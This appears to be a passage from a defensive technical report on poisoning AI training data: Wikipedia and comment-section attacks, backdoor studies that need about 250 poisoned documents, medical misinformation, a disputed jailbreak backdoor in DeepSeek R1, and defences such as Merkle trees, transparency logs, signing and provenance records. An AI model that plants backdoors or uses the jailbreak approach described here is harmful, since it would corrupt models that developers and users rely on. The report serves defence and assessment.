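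The estimate assumes that Wikipedia does not respond to the attack. Limits on the rate of editing and bans on IP addresses would probably stop anyone from reaching 6.5 per cent, as the researchers acknowledge. They also chose the best timing with hindsight. On the other hand, they allowed the attacker only one attempt per article, and their method covers only edits that somebody noticed and reversed. An attacker would not need to time a subtle false edit that no editor notices. NSA repeats the 6.5 per cent figure without these reservations.

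Smaller editions of Wikipedia were often easier targets. Of the 35 other languages examined, 22 had a higher estimate than English, and the highest was 25.3 per cent. Developers of models for those languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia because less other text is available.

Hashing the snapshot does not help, because the false sentence is already in the file when Wikipedia publishes it. Carlini and colleagues proposed copying the articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back while trusted moderators correct it. They estimated that a one-day delay would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50 to 90 per cent. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. In May 2025, the NSA still said the snapshots were taken at known times, which suggests the procedure had not changed much.

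### How many documents a backdoor needs

Control of even a hundredth of a per cent of a dataset can matter. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs barely changes as the training data grows. Researchers had long assumed that an attacker needed a fixed share of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

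The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. At each of the four sizes, they trained models on about 20 tokens per parameter, where a token is a word or part of a word. At the two smallest sizes, they also trained models on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The researchers designed these documents to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and write normally otherwise.

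The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly broken. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size by the end of training. With 100, the attack failed. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the same 250 documents were enough, though they made up only 0.00016 per cent of its training tokens.

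The team found the same pattern in smaller experiments. They taught an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German at a trigger, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests when a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data, even when the team increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

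This casts doubt on one of the NSA's suggestions, which is to add clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned data and the model "forgets" the poison. Mixing more clean text into the same training run did not weaken these backdoors. Training on clean text afterwards did weaken them, but slowly and at rates the researchers could not predict.

Souly and colleagues did not show that 250 web pages can corrupt a commercial chatbot. Gibberish is easy to measure, but in most uses it would be more a nuisance than a danger. The researchers did not test models above 13 billion parameters, or subtler backdoors such as one that makes an AI agent misbehave only in a particular situation. They also did not check whether a backdoor planted in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, survives the later stages that turn it into an assistant. In the experiment with harmful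 requests, the poison was in the fine-tuning data, which an attacker cannot reach by editing a public website. Even so, a supplier who argues that any poison in public text must be a tiny fraction of the training set has not shown that it is harmless.

### Comments on other people's pages

An attacker also has to get those documents past the developer's filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often text in a public comment section would get through. Comment sections matter because they are spread across the web, and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 97 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training set, compared with 0.067 per cent from Wikipedia.

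The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl archive and found comments on 3.4 per cent. In the saved copies, they replaced existing comments with short questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, and ran the pages through the text-extraction software and filters used for Dolma 3. They posted nothing on live sites. The last column of the table shows their rates applied to 100,000 random pages.

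| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Page passes rules on length, symbols, repetition and so on | 28.8% | 704 |
| Page passes the check for English | 40.4% | 284 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

The three filters together let through 5.5 per cent of the pages that reach them. Overall, about 0.13 per cent of random pages would carry the planted comment into the training set. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15 per cent.) The filters work on whole pages and mostly reject them for reasons unrelated to the comment. Pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2 per cent. Having a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds to get past the filters did not significantly improve their survival.

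At a success rate of 0.13 per cent, placing 250 documents takes about 190,000 attempts on random pages, most of which have no comments. Someone who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,400 attempts. Graf and colleagues consider the volume feasible for automated posting.

Other assumptions make the attack look easier than it is. The comments that the researchers replaced had already appeared on the sites, so the calculation doesn't account for spam filters or moderators. Many sites also require an account. In a separate count in the paper's appendix, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments accepted them without one. If an attacker could use only that 23 per cent, they would need roughly 850,000 random pages instead of 190,000. The estimate also rests on one set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones.

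A larger problem with combining the two studies is that their texts differed in length and content. Souly's 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total, whereas 250 comments of 37.5 words come to perhaps 12,500 tokens. Nobody has shown that so little text can plant a backdoor. Content matters because some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this, gibberish survived in only 1.2 per cent of documents, while false claims in ordinary sentences survived in 65.3 per cent. The 190,000 attempts are therefore a rough guide to the effort of getting 250 short comments into a training set, not to the effort of corrupting a model.

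Comments also complicate the claim of source, because a developer may truthfully record that a passage came from a hospital's website on a given day even though a stranger posted it as a comment on the hospital's article. For web-crawled data, the NSA suggests trusting material only if it appears on many different sites. Mass commenting weakens that test because one person can post the same claim on thousands of sites.

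Advertisements did not prove a workable way for attackers to add text to training data. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots that ad networks fill automatically and found no text advertisements in the saved pages. Nearly 93 per cent of the slots were empty containers that a browser fills only when someone opens the page. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a browser, about three-quarters of the slots filled with advertisements in separate frames, whose text is not included in the page that a crawler saves. A further 5.6 per cent contained text, but none of it came from advertisers. The study excluded sponsored articles, which publishers insert themselves.

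### How planted comments affected models

Graf and colleagues then trained five models, with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters, on text containing such comments. Each set of comments favoured one company over a rival: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. The researchers wrote 60 questions and answers for each pair and used 40 for poisoning and 20 for testing. They measured how often a model gave an answer favouring the attacker's chosen company a higher probability than the same answer with the company names swapped. Clean models did so a little more than half the time.

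The table shows the percentage-point increase over a clean model, before and after instruction tuning (later training that teaches a model to answer users). The headings give the percentage of pretraining tokens that were poisoned.

| Parameters | 0.001%, before | 0.001%, after | 0.1%, before | 0.1%, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 3.1 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
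| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Before instruction tuning, the poisoning worked on models of every size. At the lowest share of poisoned data, 0.001 per cent, it affected larger models more. This fits the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, because the same share of a larger training set contains more poisoned comments. For the largest model, that share is about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments. By the 0.13 per cent estimate, an attacker would have to try about eight million random pages to place that many.

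Instruction tuning removed most of the effect, especially in larger models. At the highest share, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of it and the largest less than 15 per cent. The one to three points that remained in the larger models may be partly noise, because there were only 20 test questions for each pair of companies. When the researchers removed the question-and-answer labels from the comments to make them look more natural, the largest model showed no effect after tuning.

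These results are reassuring about mild brand preferences but less so about backdoors. Ordinary instruction tuning trains a model to answer many kinds of questions, which may remove a general slant, but the tuning data is unlikely to include an attacker's secret trigger. The largest model was also small by current standards. An assessor therefore should not accept instruction tuning as a substitute for evidence about the pretraining data.

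### False medical claims

In medicine, an attacker can do harm without a trigger if a model repeats false statements about treatments. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber and colleagues put medical misinformation into language models' training data. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, misinformation amounting to 0.001 per cent of the data increased harmful completions by 4.8 per cent when testers used adversarial prompts. The models' scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

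The 4.8 per cent increase is modest, and answers to adversarial prompts may not reflect what a doctor would see in ordinary use. The unchanged benchmark scores are more troubling, because a hospital that chooses a model by them could not tell the poisoned version from a clean one. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* adds that having medical experts screen so much training data would be impractical and prohibitively expensive. Alber and colleagues instead proposed checking a model's answers against a database of established medical relationships.

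Some subjects may be more vulnerable to data poisoning than others. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* counts medical terms in The Pile, a public collection of training text. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were among the most frequent, and the names of specific medicines were among the rarest. A false claim about a rarely mentioned medicine may therefore be offset by few correct ones.

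The web already contains bad medical advice written by people who believe it, so training data can cause harm even if nobody intends it. Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon whose team worked on the study, told NYU Langone that language models depend heavily on unverified data, which leaves them open to low-quality information as well as to attack. The assessor of a medical model therefore also needs evidence that the medical content is accurate.

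### Whether public code poisoned DeepSeek R1

All these studies used simulations or models that the researchers had trained or fine-tuned themselves. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, a February 2025 blog post, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) claimed to have found a real case. They reported that a short prompt could make R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, ignore its safety rules. Pliny is the pseudonym of a well-known writer of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its developer has forbidden. The prompt mentioned Pliny's online name and told R1 to free itself as other models had been freed.

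It worked without an internet connection, so R1 could not have looked up Pliny's jailbreaks. The authors concluded that DeepSeek had trained R1 on Pliny's public code repository, which held jailbreaks for more than 25 models, and that the repository had acted as a hidden backdoor. They also noted that six months earlier, a participant in an online discussion had predicted such a delay between publishing malicious text and seeing its effects.

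The evidence that R1 learned a backdoor from Pliny's repository is weak. Pliny was widely discussed online, so R1 may well have learned about him during training, and a model that knows his reputation could play the part of a "liberated" AI without having seen any of his prompts. R1 was also easy to jailbreak by other means. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on it and found serious gaps in its safeguards. If many unrelated prompts work, the success of one that names Pliny is not evidence of poisoning.

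Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator report no control test. Souly and colleagues tested their models with phrases similar to the trigger to check that only the real trigger worked. A similar test on R1 would replace Pliny's name with an invented one and compare how often the model complied. If it complied just as often with the invented name, the backdoor theory would lose its main support.

A large difference would not show whether R1 had learned from the repository itself or from articles about Pliny. Settling that would require searching DeepSeek's training data for the repository and, ideally, training a comparable model without it. Even then, the repository's presence would show only that DeepSeek had collected public text that weakened its model's safeguards. Calling it deliberate poisoning would require evidence that someone had published the text for that purpose, and there is no such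 evidence in the blog post.

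## Making changes to stored data detectable

An investigator who searched DeepSeek's files for Pliny's prompts would first have to know that nobody had changed the files since DeepSeek trained R1. If someone had deleted the repository or added it afterwards, the files themselves would probably show no trace. A developer can prepare for such questions by making a record of its data before training. For the flood archive, this takes seven steps:

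1. Fix a snapshot. The developer exports all 280,320,000 readings in a set order and format, and nobody edits that copy again. The format matters because 2.5 m and 2.50 m are the same level but have different hashes.
2. Hash each record, including the gauge's number and the time as well as the level. An intruder could change anything outside the hash without detection.
3. Combine the hashes in a Merkle tree, which reduces them to a single hash called the root.
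4. Sign the root.
5. Send the root to an outside timestamping service, which signs a statement of when it arrived.
6. Publish the signed root in a transparency log, a public record that grows but never loses entries.
7. Before every training run, compute the root again from the stored data and compare it with the published one. If they differ, do not train.

After a failed check, the NSA wants a full audit of the database to find out what changed. The developer will also need an untouched copy to restore. *Trainwreck* (2023), a paper on sabotaging image classifiers, lists such a copy first among its defences and recommends SHA-256 or SHA-512 over the older hash function MD5. People can now easily construct two files with the same MD5 hash, so a supplier could get a harmless file approved and later replace it with a harmful one without changing the hash.

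### One hash for 280 million readings

A Merkle tree, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, lets someone locate a change in an archive and check one reading without having the other readings. A single hash of the whole archive would reveal a change but not its location, and checking one reading would require all the others. The table shows how a computer builds a Merkle tree from eight readings.

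| Level | What the computer hashes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | Each reading separately | H1, H2, H3, H4, H5, H6, H7, H8 |
| Pairs | H1 with H2, H3 with H4, and so on | H12, H34, H56, H78 |
| Fours | H12 with H34, and H56 with H78 | H1234, H5678 |
| Root | H1234 with H5678 | The root |

To prove that reading 3 belongs to the set, the developer supplies the reading and the hashes H4, H12 and H5678. The verifier hashes the reading to get H3, combines that with H4 to get H34, combines H12 with H34 to get H1234, and combines H1234 with H5678 to get the root. If the result matches the signed root, the reading was in the set. A false reading would produce a different root unless the developer could break the hash function.

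Doubling the number of readings adds only one hash to the proof. Twenty-eight hashes are enough for 268,435,456 readings, so a proof for any of the flood archive's 280,320,000 readings needs at most 29 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 928 bytes. If the developer has kept all the tree's hashes, which take up about 18 gigabytes, a program can also locate a single altered reading in at most 29 steps by starting at the root and following the branch that differs.

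*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, an experimental internet specification by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, defines the tree exactly. It puts a byte with the value 0 before each record and a byte with the value 1 before each pair of hashes. Without these bytes, an attacker could present H1 and H2 together as a record, and the proof would pass.

A proof that one reading is present does not show that all the others are, so the signed statement should give the number of readings as well as the root.

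### Dating the record

A single signature on the root covers every reading, but it is poor evidence of when the signer made it, because anyone can set a computer's clock back. Timestamping services supply an independent date. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) describes how the client submits a hash and the service returns a signed statement of the date and time. The service never has to see the data.

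For the flood archive, such a statement could prove that the file existed by noon on 2 March 2026, though the developer may have made it long before then. The date is reliable only if the service's private key stays secret, since anyone who steals the key can issue backdated statements.

### How a log proves that it only grows

Transparency logs became important because of a weakness in web security. Browsers accept certificates from hundreds of certificate authorities, and any of them can vouch for a false key for any website. Hackers exploited this by breaking into authorities such as DigiNotar. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs, where website owners can look for any they did not request. Laurie and colleagues note that the same mechanism could record any kind of binary data. In a log for datasets, each entry would be a signed root, and the river agency could watch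 for entries that falsely used its name.

The log is itself a Merkle tree, with one leaf for each entry. The operator periodically signs a checkpoint, which consists of the tree's current root and the number of entries. Suppose a reader saved a checkpoint when the log had six entries, and it now has eight. In the notation of the table above, the old root was the hash of H1234 and H56. The operator supplies H1234, H56 and H78. The reader combines H1234 with H56 and checks that the result is the old root. Then the reader combines H56 with H78 to get H5678, combines H1234 with H5678, and checks that the result is the new root.

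If both match, the first six entries are the same in both versions, because an operator who had removed or rewritten one of them could not produce hashes that fit both roots. The proof stays short as the log grows. For a log with a million entries, it contains at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

In Certificate Transparency, a log operator can respond to a submission with a signed promise to include it in the log. Anyone who holds that promise can later demand proof of inclusion, and the promise is evidence against an operator who can't provide it. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, points out that users of newer kinds of log check a proof of inclusion instead of relying on the promise.

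### Co-signers

An operator can still cheat by keeping two logs. It could show the assessor a log with the root of the clean archive and the training server a log with the root of an altered one. Each log would only grow, so every proof would pass. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this gap and conclude that users of their system must treat each log as a trusted third party. Even if the operator is honest, a thief with the log's private key could show a false version to a chosen victim.

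Readers can discover the deception only if someone other than the operator shows them what others have seen. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) assigns this job to independent co-signers called witnesses. A witness stores the last checkpoint it signed and signs a new one only after checking a proof that it extends the old one. According to the *tlog cosignature* specification, users can require signatures from a quorum, or sufficient number, of witnesses before they trust a proof of inclusion.

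The size of the quorum determines how many witnesses would have to cheat for two conflicting checkpoints to be accepted. Suppose there are 15 witnesses and a verifier requires 10 signatures. Two conflicting checkpoints would need 20 signatures between them, so at least 5 witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. With a quorum of 8, one dishonest witness could be enough.

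Syta and colleagues showed that even very large groups of witnesses are practical. Their system, CoSi, collected signatures from 8,000 witnesses in about two seconds on a test network with realistic delays, and combined them into one signature of roughly 100 bytes. Adding CoSi to an existing certificate log required changing 315 lines of code. In their timestamping service, the witnesses also compare each proposed time with their own clocks, so someone who steals the service's key can backdate a statement only by a limited amount.

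Real networks are much smaller. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports 15 purpose-built devices held by trusted custodians. All the devices come from a single team, TrustFabric. Anyone can inspect the hardware designs and software, but a flaw that everyone missed could affect all 15. An assessor should therefore count independent organisations rather than devices.

The people who use a log and those who monitor it also have to trust some of the same witnesses. A contributor to the mailing list for Sigsum, an open-source log system, described how an operator could show a user and a monitor different logs without anyone noticing if the two trusted entirely different witnesses. In the flood example, the agency that watches for false entries and the assessor who relies on the log should agree on a list of witnesses. *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) announced a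 feature that could make it easier for users to choose the same list.

Witnesses do not normally check what the entries contain, so they would sign a checkpoint that includes the root of a poisoned archive.

### A signed file, a log or a blockchain

A blockchain is another public record that is hard to rewrite. Many computers keep copies, and shared rules determine which new entries they accept, so no single operator controls the record. A developer would publish only the 32-byte root there.

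| Method | Whom the verifier must trust | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Signed file | The signer, to protect the key and not to sign a replacement with an old date | Almost nothing |
| Log with co-signers | Enough of the witnesses not to conspire, and somebody to watch for false entries | Running the log and finding independent witnesses, plus a few seconds' delay |
| Blockchain | That no group controls enough of the network to rewrite it, and whoever reads the chain on the verifier's behalf | Usually a fee for each entry, a wait for confirmation, and specialised software |

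A signed file is enough if the verifier trusts the signer and is only worried about changes in transit. It gives little protection against changes made by the developer. For the flood archive, a log is a better choice because the developer, the river agency and the assessor could each nominate witnesses. A blockchain makes more sense when the parties cannot agree on any witnesses.

The methods can also be combined. *Witnessing Sigstore’s transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain*, a post on a personal blog, proposes using Ethereum as a witness for the log of Sigstore, a software-signing service.

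### What a commitment would have caught in *Poisoned Acoustics*

In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) attacked a model that identifies vehicles by sound and then built a defence using a Merkle tree. The dataset contained about 9,600 recordings from road junctions in Melbourne, of which 84 per cent were of cars and less than 3 per cent were of trucks. Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings, 0.5 per cent of the dataset, as cars. Over three training runs, the resulting models mistook an average of 95.7 per cent of the trucks in the test set for cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6 per cent.

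Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect such an attack. If trucks make up 3 per cent of the test recordings, misclassifying every truck lowers accuracy by at most three percentage points. The same is true of any rare class, including pedestrians and cyclists, which are the most important for a driving system to recognise.

The experiment itself is less convincing. A program that answered "car" every time would score about 84 per cent, only slightly worse than the clean model. If the clean model had recognised most trucks, the poisoned model's failure on almost all of them should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points, but accuracy did not fall. Either the clean model was already poor at recognising trucks, or the poisoned one improved on other vehicles. Dahme does not report the clean model's score for trucks. At the highest poisoning rate, the paper lists 192 relabelled trucks, more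 than the roughly 182 in the training set. Because the training set was so small, even the 48 changed labels affected about a quarter of the truck examples, so the result is weak evidence about a dataset with thousands of trucks.

The defence does not depend on those results. For each recording, Dahme hashes together its identifier, its label, and the hashes of its sound file and its spectrogram (a picture of the sound's frequencies, on which the model trains). Each combined hash is a leaf of the tree. Before loading any data, the training program recomputes the root and stops if it doesn't match the committed one, so changing even one label after the commitment would prevent training from starting.

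The commitment comes after the software has produced the spectrograms, so it cannot reveal changes made before then. Dahme's list of possible attackers includes a compromised annotation firm. If the firm supplied the 48 wrong labels, the tree would include them and the check would pass. Dahme also proposes that each stage of the pipeline sign its output for the next. This would reveal changes made to the labels between the firm and the developer, but not wrong labels supplied by the firm, because its signature on them would be valid. Reporting results for each type of vehicle would reveal the failure in both cases, provided the labels in the test set were right.

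### How developers sign models and datasets

Traditional signing requires people to guard a private key for years, and many do it badly. Sigstore, a free service for signing software, removes that burden. As *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) explains, an engineer first logs in with an existing account, such as a Google or GitHub account. The signing tool creates a new key pair, and Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, issues a one-time certificate that links the public key to the account. The tool signs the file, and a transparency log called Rekor records the event. This leaves no long-lived key to steal, although someone who takes over the engineer's account can still sign files as the engineer.

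In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a common format for signing AI models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a list of files with the hash of each and one signature over the whole list. The list can include datasets as well as model weights and configuration files. Signers can use Sigstore, a company's own certificates or a plain pair of keys.

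The format lists one hash per file, so a flood archive stored as a single file gets a single hash. If the developer splits the archive into 240 monthly files, each gets its own hash, and a failed check identifies the affected month. Proving that a particular reading belongs to the archive would still require a hash tree of individual readings.

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that since March 2025 the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. It signs them just before publication, so the signatures reveal only changes made after that point. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) reports that Google's model hub, Kaggle, has also integrated the signing format.

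Practice elsewhere has been less consistent. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that Hugging Face, a large public hub for models and datasets, let users sign their uploads but did not publish their keys, so outsiders had to rely on the site to tell them whether a signature was valid. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (August 2026) described signing a complete release as still rare on open model hubs. Many publishers sign only the weights or the packaged program and leave out the templates that prepare a model's input. The paper's attack uses such unsigned files. Signing the entire release would stop it, provided users check the signature when they run the model. A dataset with signed images and unsigned captions would have the same weakness.

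Signing datasets is technically no harder than signing models, but the adoption that NVIDIA and OpenSSF report is for models. In a conference talk, Maruseac (2025) described the goal of letting users look up every model trained on a poisoned dataset. This would need signed records that link each dataset to the models trained on it.

### Why the guidance asks for quantum-resistant signatures

The NSA advises developers to use quantum-resistant signatures for training and fine-tuning data. A sufficiently large quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm to work out most current private keys from their public keys. No known machine is large enough yet, but safety-critical models and the records behind them may remain in use for decades. An attacker in 2040 might recover the flood developer's private key, sign an altered archive and backdate the signature to 2026.

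Hashes are much less vulnerable. The best known quantum attack would still need about 2^128 steps to find data that matches a given SHA-256 hash, so Merkle trees can stay as they are. If independent parties saved the developer's root in 2026, their copies would also expose the forged archive. A later forger could imitate the signatures on those copies but could not change the stored copies themselves.

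Dahme uses ML-DSA-65, a quantum-resistant signature scheme that NIST standardised in August 2024. Each signature takes about 3,300 bytes, compared with 64 for a common current scheme. The difference hardly matters for one signature on a root, but signing every flood reading separately would add over 900 gigabytes.

### Data altered before the first hash

A hash made in March 2026 cannot reveal that somebody changed the 2009 readings in 2015. The agency can reduce this risk by hashing or signing data as close to its origin as possible. A gauge could sign each reading, or the agency could publish a new root every month, which would leave an attacker only a month to alter readings unnoticed. For archived readings, an assessor can compare the current file with any older copies, such as printed yearbooks or a university's download from 2012.

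Web pages are harder to protect because, as the NSA points out, a crawled dataset has no original version to hash. The agency recommends that developers sign a dataset when they take it in. The signature records when the developer became responsible for the data, but not what happened to it before then.

### Stolen keys and dishonest insiders

Someone who has stolen the developer's private key, or an employee authorised to sign, can alter the archive, build a new tree and sign its root. A training program that checks only for a valid signature will accept the altered archive.

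The assessor can prevent this by writing the root itself into the certificate. The altered archive has a different root, so it fails the check no matter who signed it. A log also helps, because the attacker can add a new root but cannot remove the old one or insert the new one earlier in the log. The developer still has to monitor the log, or the false entry may go unnoticed.

The NSA asks for signed revisions and recommends an append-only database where feasible. Both help an investigator find the person responsible for a change, but they do not stop a trusted employee from changing the data. Requiring a second person to approve every new root would force a dishonest employee to find an accomplice or deceive a colleague.

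### Checks that nobody runs

The celebrity-face datasets PubFig and FaceScrub came with hashes for years, but most people who downloaded the datasets probably never checked the hashes. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each dataset and found that only one script per dataset could check them. The FaceScrub script did this by default, while PubFig users had to run a separate program.

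Signing has become easier, but checking signatures is still difficult. *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (Kalu, Tran and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 3,900 discussions of problems with Sigstore and four similar systems from November 2021 to November 2025. Command-line tools, the rules for which signatures to accept, and verification were among the most common sources of trouble. Such difficulties give people a reason to skip checks, but the study counted complaints, so it does not show how often they did.

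The training program should therefore run the check automatically and refuse to continue unless it passes. The expected root should be stored where an intruder on the training server cannot edit it. An assessor can test this by changing one reading in a copy of the archive and starting a training run. If the run proceeds, the check is missing or broken. Someone could still change the file after the check and before training reads it, so the program should read from a locked copy or verify each batch as it loads.

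### Hashes that reject harmless changes

Hash checks also reject images that a website has merely recompressed. Carlini and colleagues measured the loss for Conceptual Captions 3M, a list of 3.3 million images, by comparing files downloaded in 2018 with files downloaded in 2023.

| Result in 2023 | Images | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| No longer online | 0.4 million | 12% |
| Online, but with a different hash | 1.8 million | 55% |
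| Online, with the same hash | 1.1 million | 33% |

A developer who enforced the hashes would have discarded 62 per cent of the images that were still available. The loss will vary between datasets and grow with time. For DataComp, another image list, *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports that 76.1 per cent of the addresses tried by early April 2026 still delivered a file. That figure includes every download, whether or not its hash matched, so the share of unchanged images is at most 76.1 per cent.

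A perceptual hash stays roughly the same when an image changes slightly, which makes it useful for finding copies. Checking images this way would keep more of them than a stricter match, but Carlini and colleagues advise against it as a defence because an attacker can craft a poisoned image to match the perceptual hash of the original.

A similarity match can suggest where a line of text came from, but it is not evidence that the line is unaltered. *OriginBlame* (2026), which describes a tool for tracing training records to their sources, tested tracing after 10 per cent of the lines in a dataset were edited, 5 per cent were deleted and 5 per cent were added. Exact hashes recovered the origin of 85 to 87 per cent of the lines, and comparing meaning recovered another 10 to 13 per cent. That is useful for keeping records after routine editing. But the test used random edits, and a medical instruction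 with "5 mg" changed to "50 mg" would still look very similar to the original.

Keeping the files avoids the choice between losing data and accepting changes. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) stores the images themselves instead of listing their addresses, so routine changes on other websites don't affect the dataset. This is possible because the images are understood to be in the public domain. A developer who has only a list of addresses can at least keep a private copy of what it downloaded and build its own hash tree, which protects the images from then on but not from a substitution before the download.

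## Recording where data came from and what was done to it

A hash tree protects data only once the tree is built, and it has no record of what happened to the data earlier. To trace that history, an assessor needs a provenance record, preferably one that people and programs wrote as they did the work. A usable record gives the data's source, the time and method of collection, and each later change with the version of the code that made it. For each step, it also names the person or tool responsible and gives the hashes of the data before and after.

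### One gauge from river to training set

Suppose gauge 217 in the flood archive measured in feet until 2014. On 14 November 2013 it reported 8.20 feet at 06:15 and 8.60 feet at 06:45, but the 06:30 reading never arrived. The table shows how the developer's pipeline processes these values, with each hash shortened to four characters.

| Step and date | What happened | Responsible | Hash before | Hash after |
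|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection, 14 November 2013 | A float gauge reported 8.20 ft and 8.60 ft | River agency, telemetry program 3.1 | None | 4e9a |
| Conversion, 9 February 2026 | The program multiplied by 0.3048 and rounded to the millimetre, giving 2.499 m and 2.621 m | Engineer A, conversion program 1.4 | 4e9a | b07c |
| Gap-filling, 9 February 2026 | The program added 2.560 m at 06:30, halfway between the neighbours, and marked it as interpolated | Engineer A, gap-filling program 2.0 | b07c | 91d3 |
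| Splitting, 16 February 2026 | Readings up to the end of 2021 went into the training set and later ones into the test set | Engineer B, splitting program 1.1 | 91d3 | c5f8 (training), 2ab6 (test) |

The output hash of each step matches the input hash of the next. If someone had run an unrecorded program on the file between conversion and gap-filling, the input hash for gap-filling would have been something other than b07c. An outsider with the agency's file and the same program versions can also repeat the last three steps and compare the results.

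A record with a missing field can be dangerous even if every hash matches. The NSA lists an unannounced change of units, from miles to kilometres, as a cause of data drift, in which a system's inputs gradually stop resembling its training data. Gauge 217 switched to metres in 2014. If its record gives no unit, the conversion program will treat a flood level of 2.50 m as 2.50 feet and store 0.76 m.

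The interpolation mark shows that 2.560 m is an estimate, so an inspector checking the gauge's accuracy should leave it out. The estimate could also distort the model's test results. If the developer had assigned readings to the two sets at random, the 06:15 and 06:45 readings might have gone into the training set and the 06:30 reading into the test set. The developer would then be testing the model on a value calculated from its training data. Splitting by date avoids this in almost every case.

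The NSA wants developers to store each lasting change to a data element as a new entry and document the change. For the flood archive, one record per monthly file and a mark on every interpolated value are enough. They give the same information as 280 million separate histories, because all the other readings in a file went through the same steps.

### What each format ties together

Keeping this record in a standard format rather than a spreadsheet helps other organisations' software read it reliably. Several such formats exist, and each records a different kind of connection.

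| Format | What it connects | Use for the flood model |
|---|---|---|
| W3C PROV | Files, the steps that produced them, and the people or programs responsible | Linking the file in metres to the file in feet and to engineer A |
| in-toto attestation | The hash of a file and a signed claim about it | Stating that file 91d3 has gaps of up to an hour filled |
| SLSA provenance | A software package and the source code and build system that produced it | Showing which code produced conversion program 1.4 |
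| AI bill of materials | An AI system and its components | Listing the archive, the programs and the model |
| C2PA content credential | A media file and a signed history of its capture and editing | Supporting an inspector's photograph of the gauge |

W3C, the standards body for the web, published the PROV vocabulary in 2013. Its fixed terms for relations, such as "was generated by" and "used", let programs join records from different organisations. PROV does not require signatures, so a developer who wants tamper evidence has to add it. Software can write some of these records automatically. For example, MLflow2PROV extracts them from common machine-learning software, according to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025).

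According to slides from KubeCon India, an in-toto attestation has a subject, which identifies a file by its hash, and a predicate, which contains the claim. Because the signature covers both, nobody can move the claim to a different file. In April 2025, CNCF (2025), the foundation that hosts in-toto, announced that the project had graduated, which is CNCF's highest maturity level. However, in-toto's project page describes the attestation framework as still under development.

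SLSA defines levels of protection for building software. At Build Level 2, a hosted platform produces an authenticated record of the build. At Level 3, the platform must also isolate builds from one another and prevent them from accessing its signing keys. Version 1.2, released in November 2025, added requirements for how people write, review and manage source code (SLSA, 2025). The record depends heavily on the platform. According to the documentation for *package v1*, a programming library for SLSA records, the accuracy and completeness of the listed inputs depend on the named builder.

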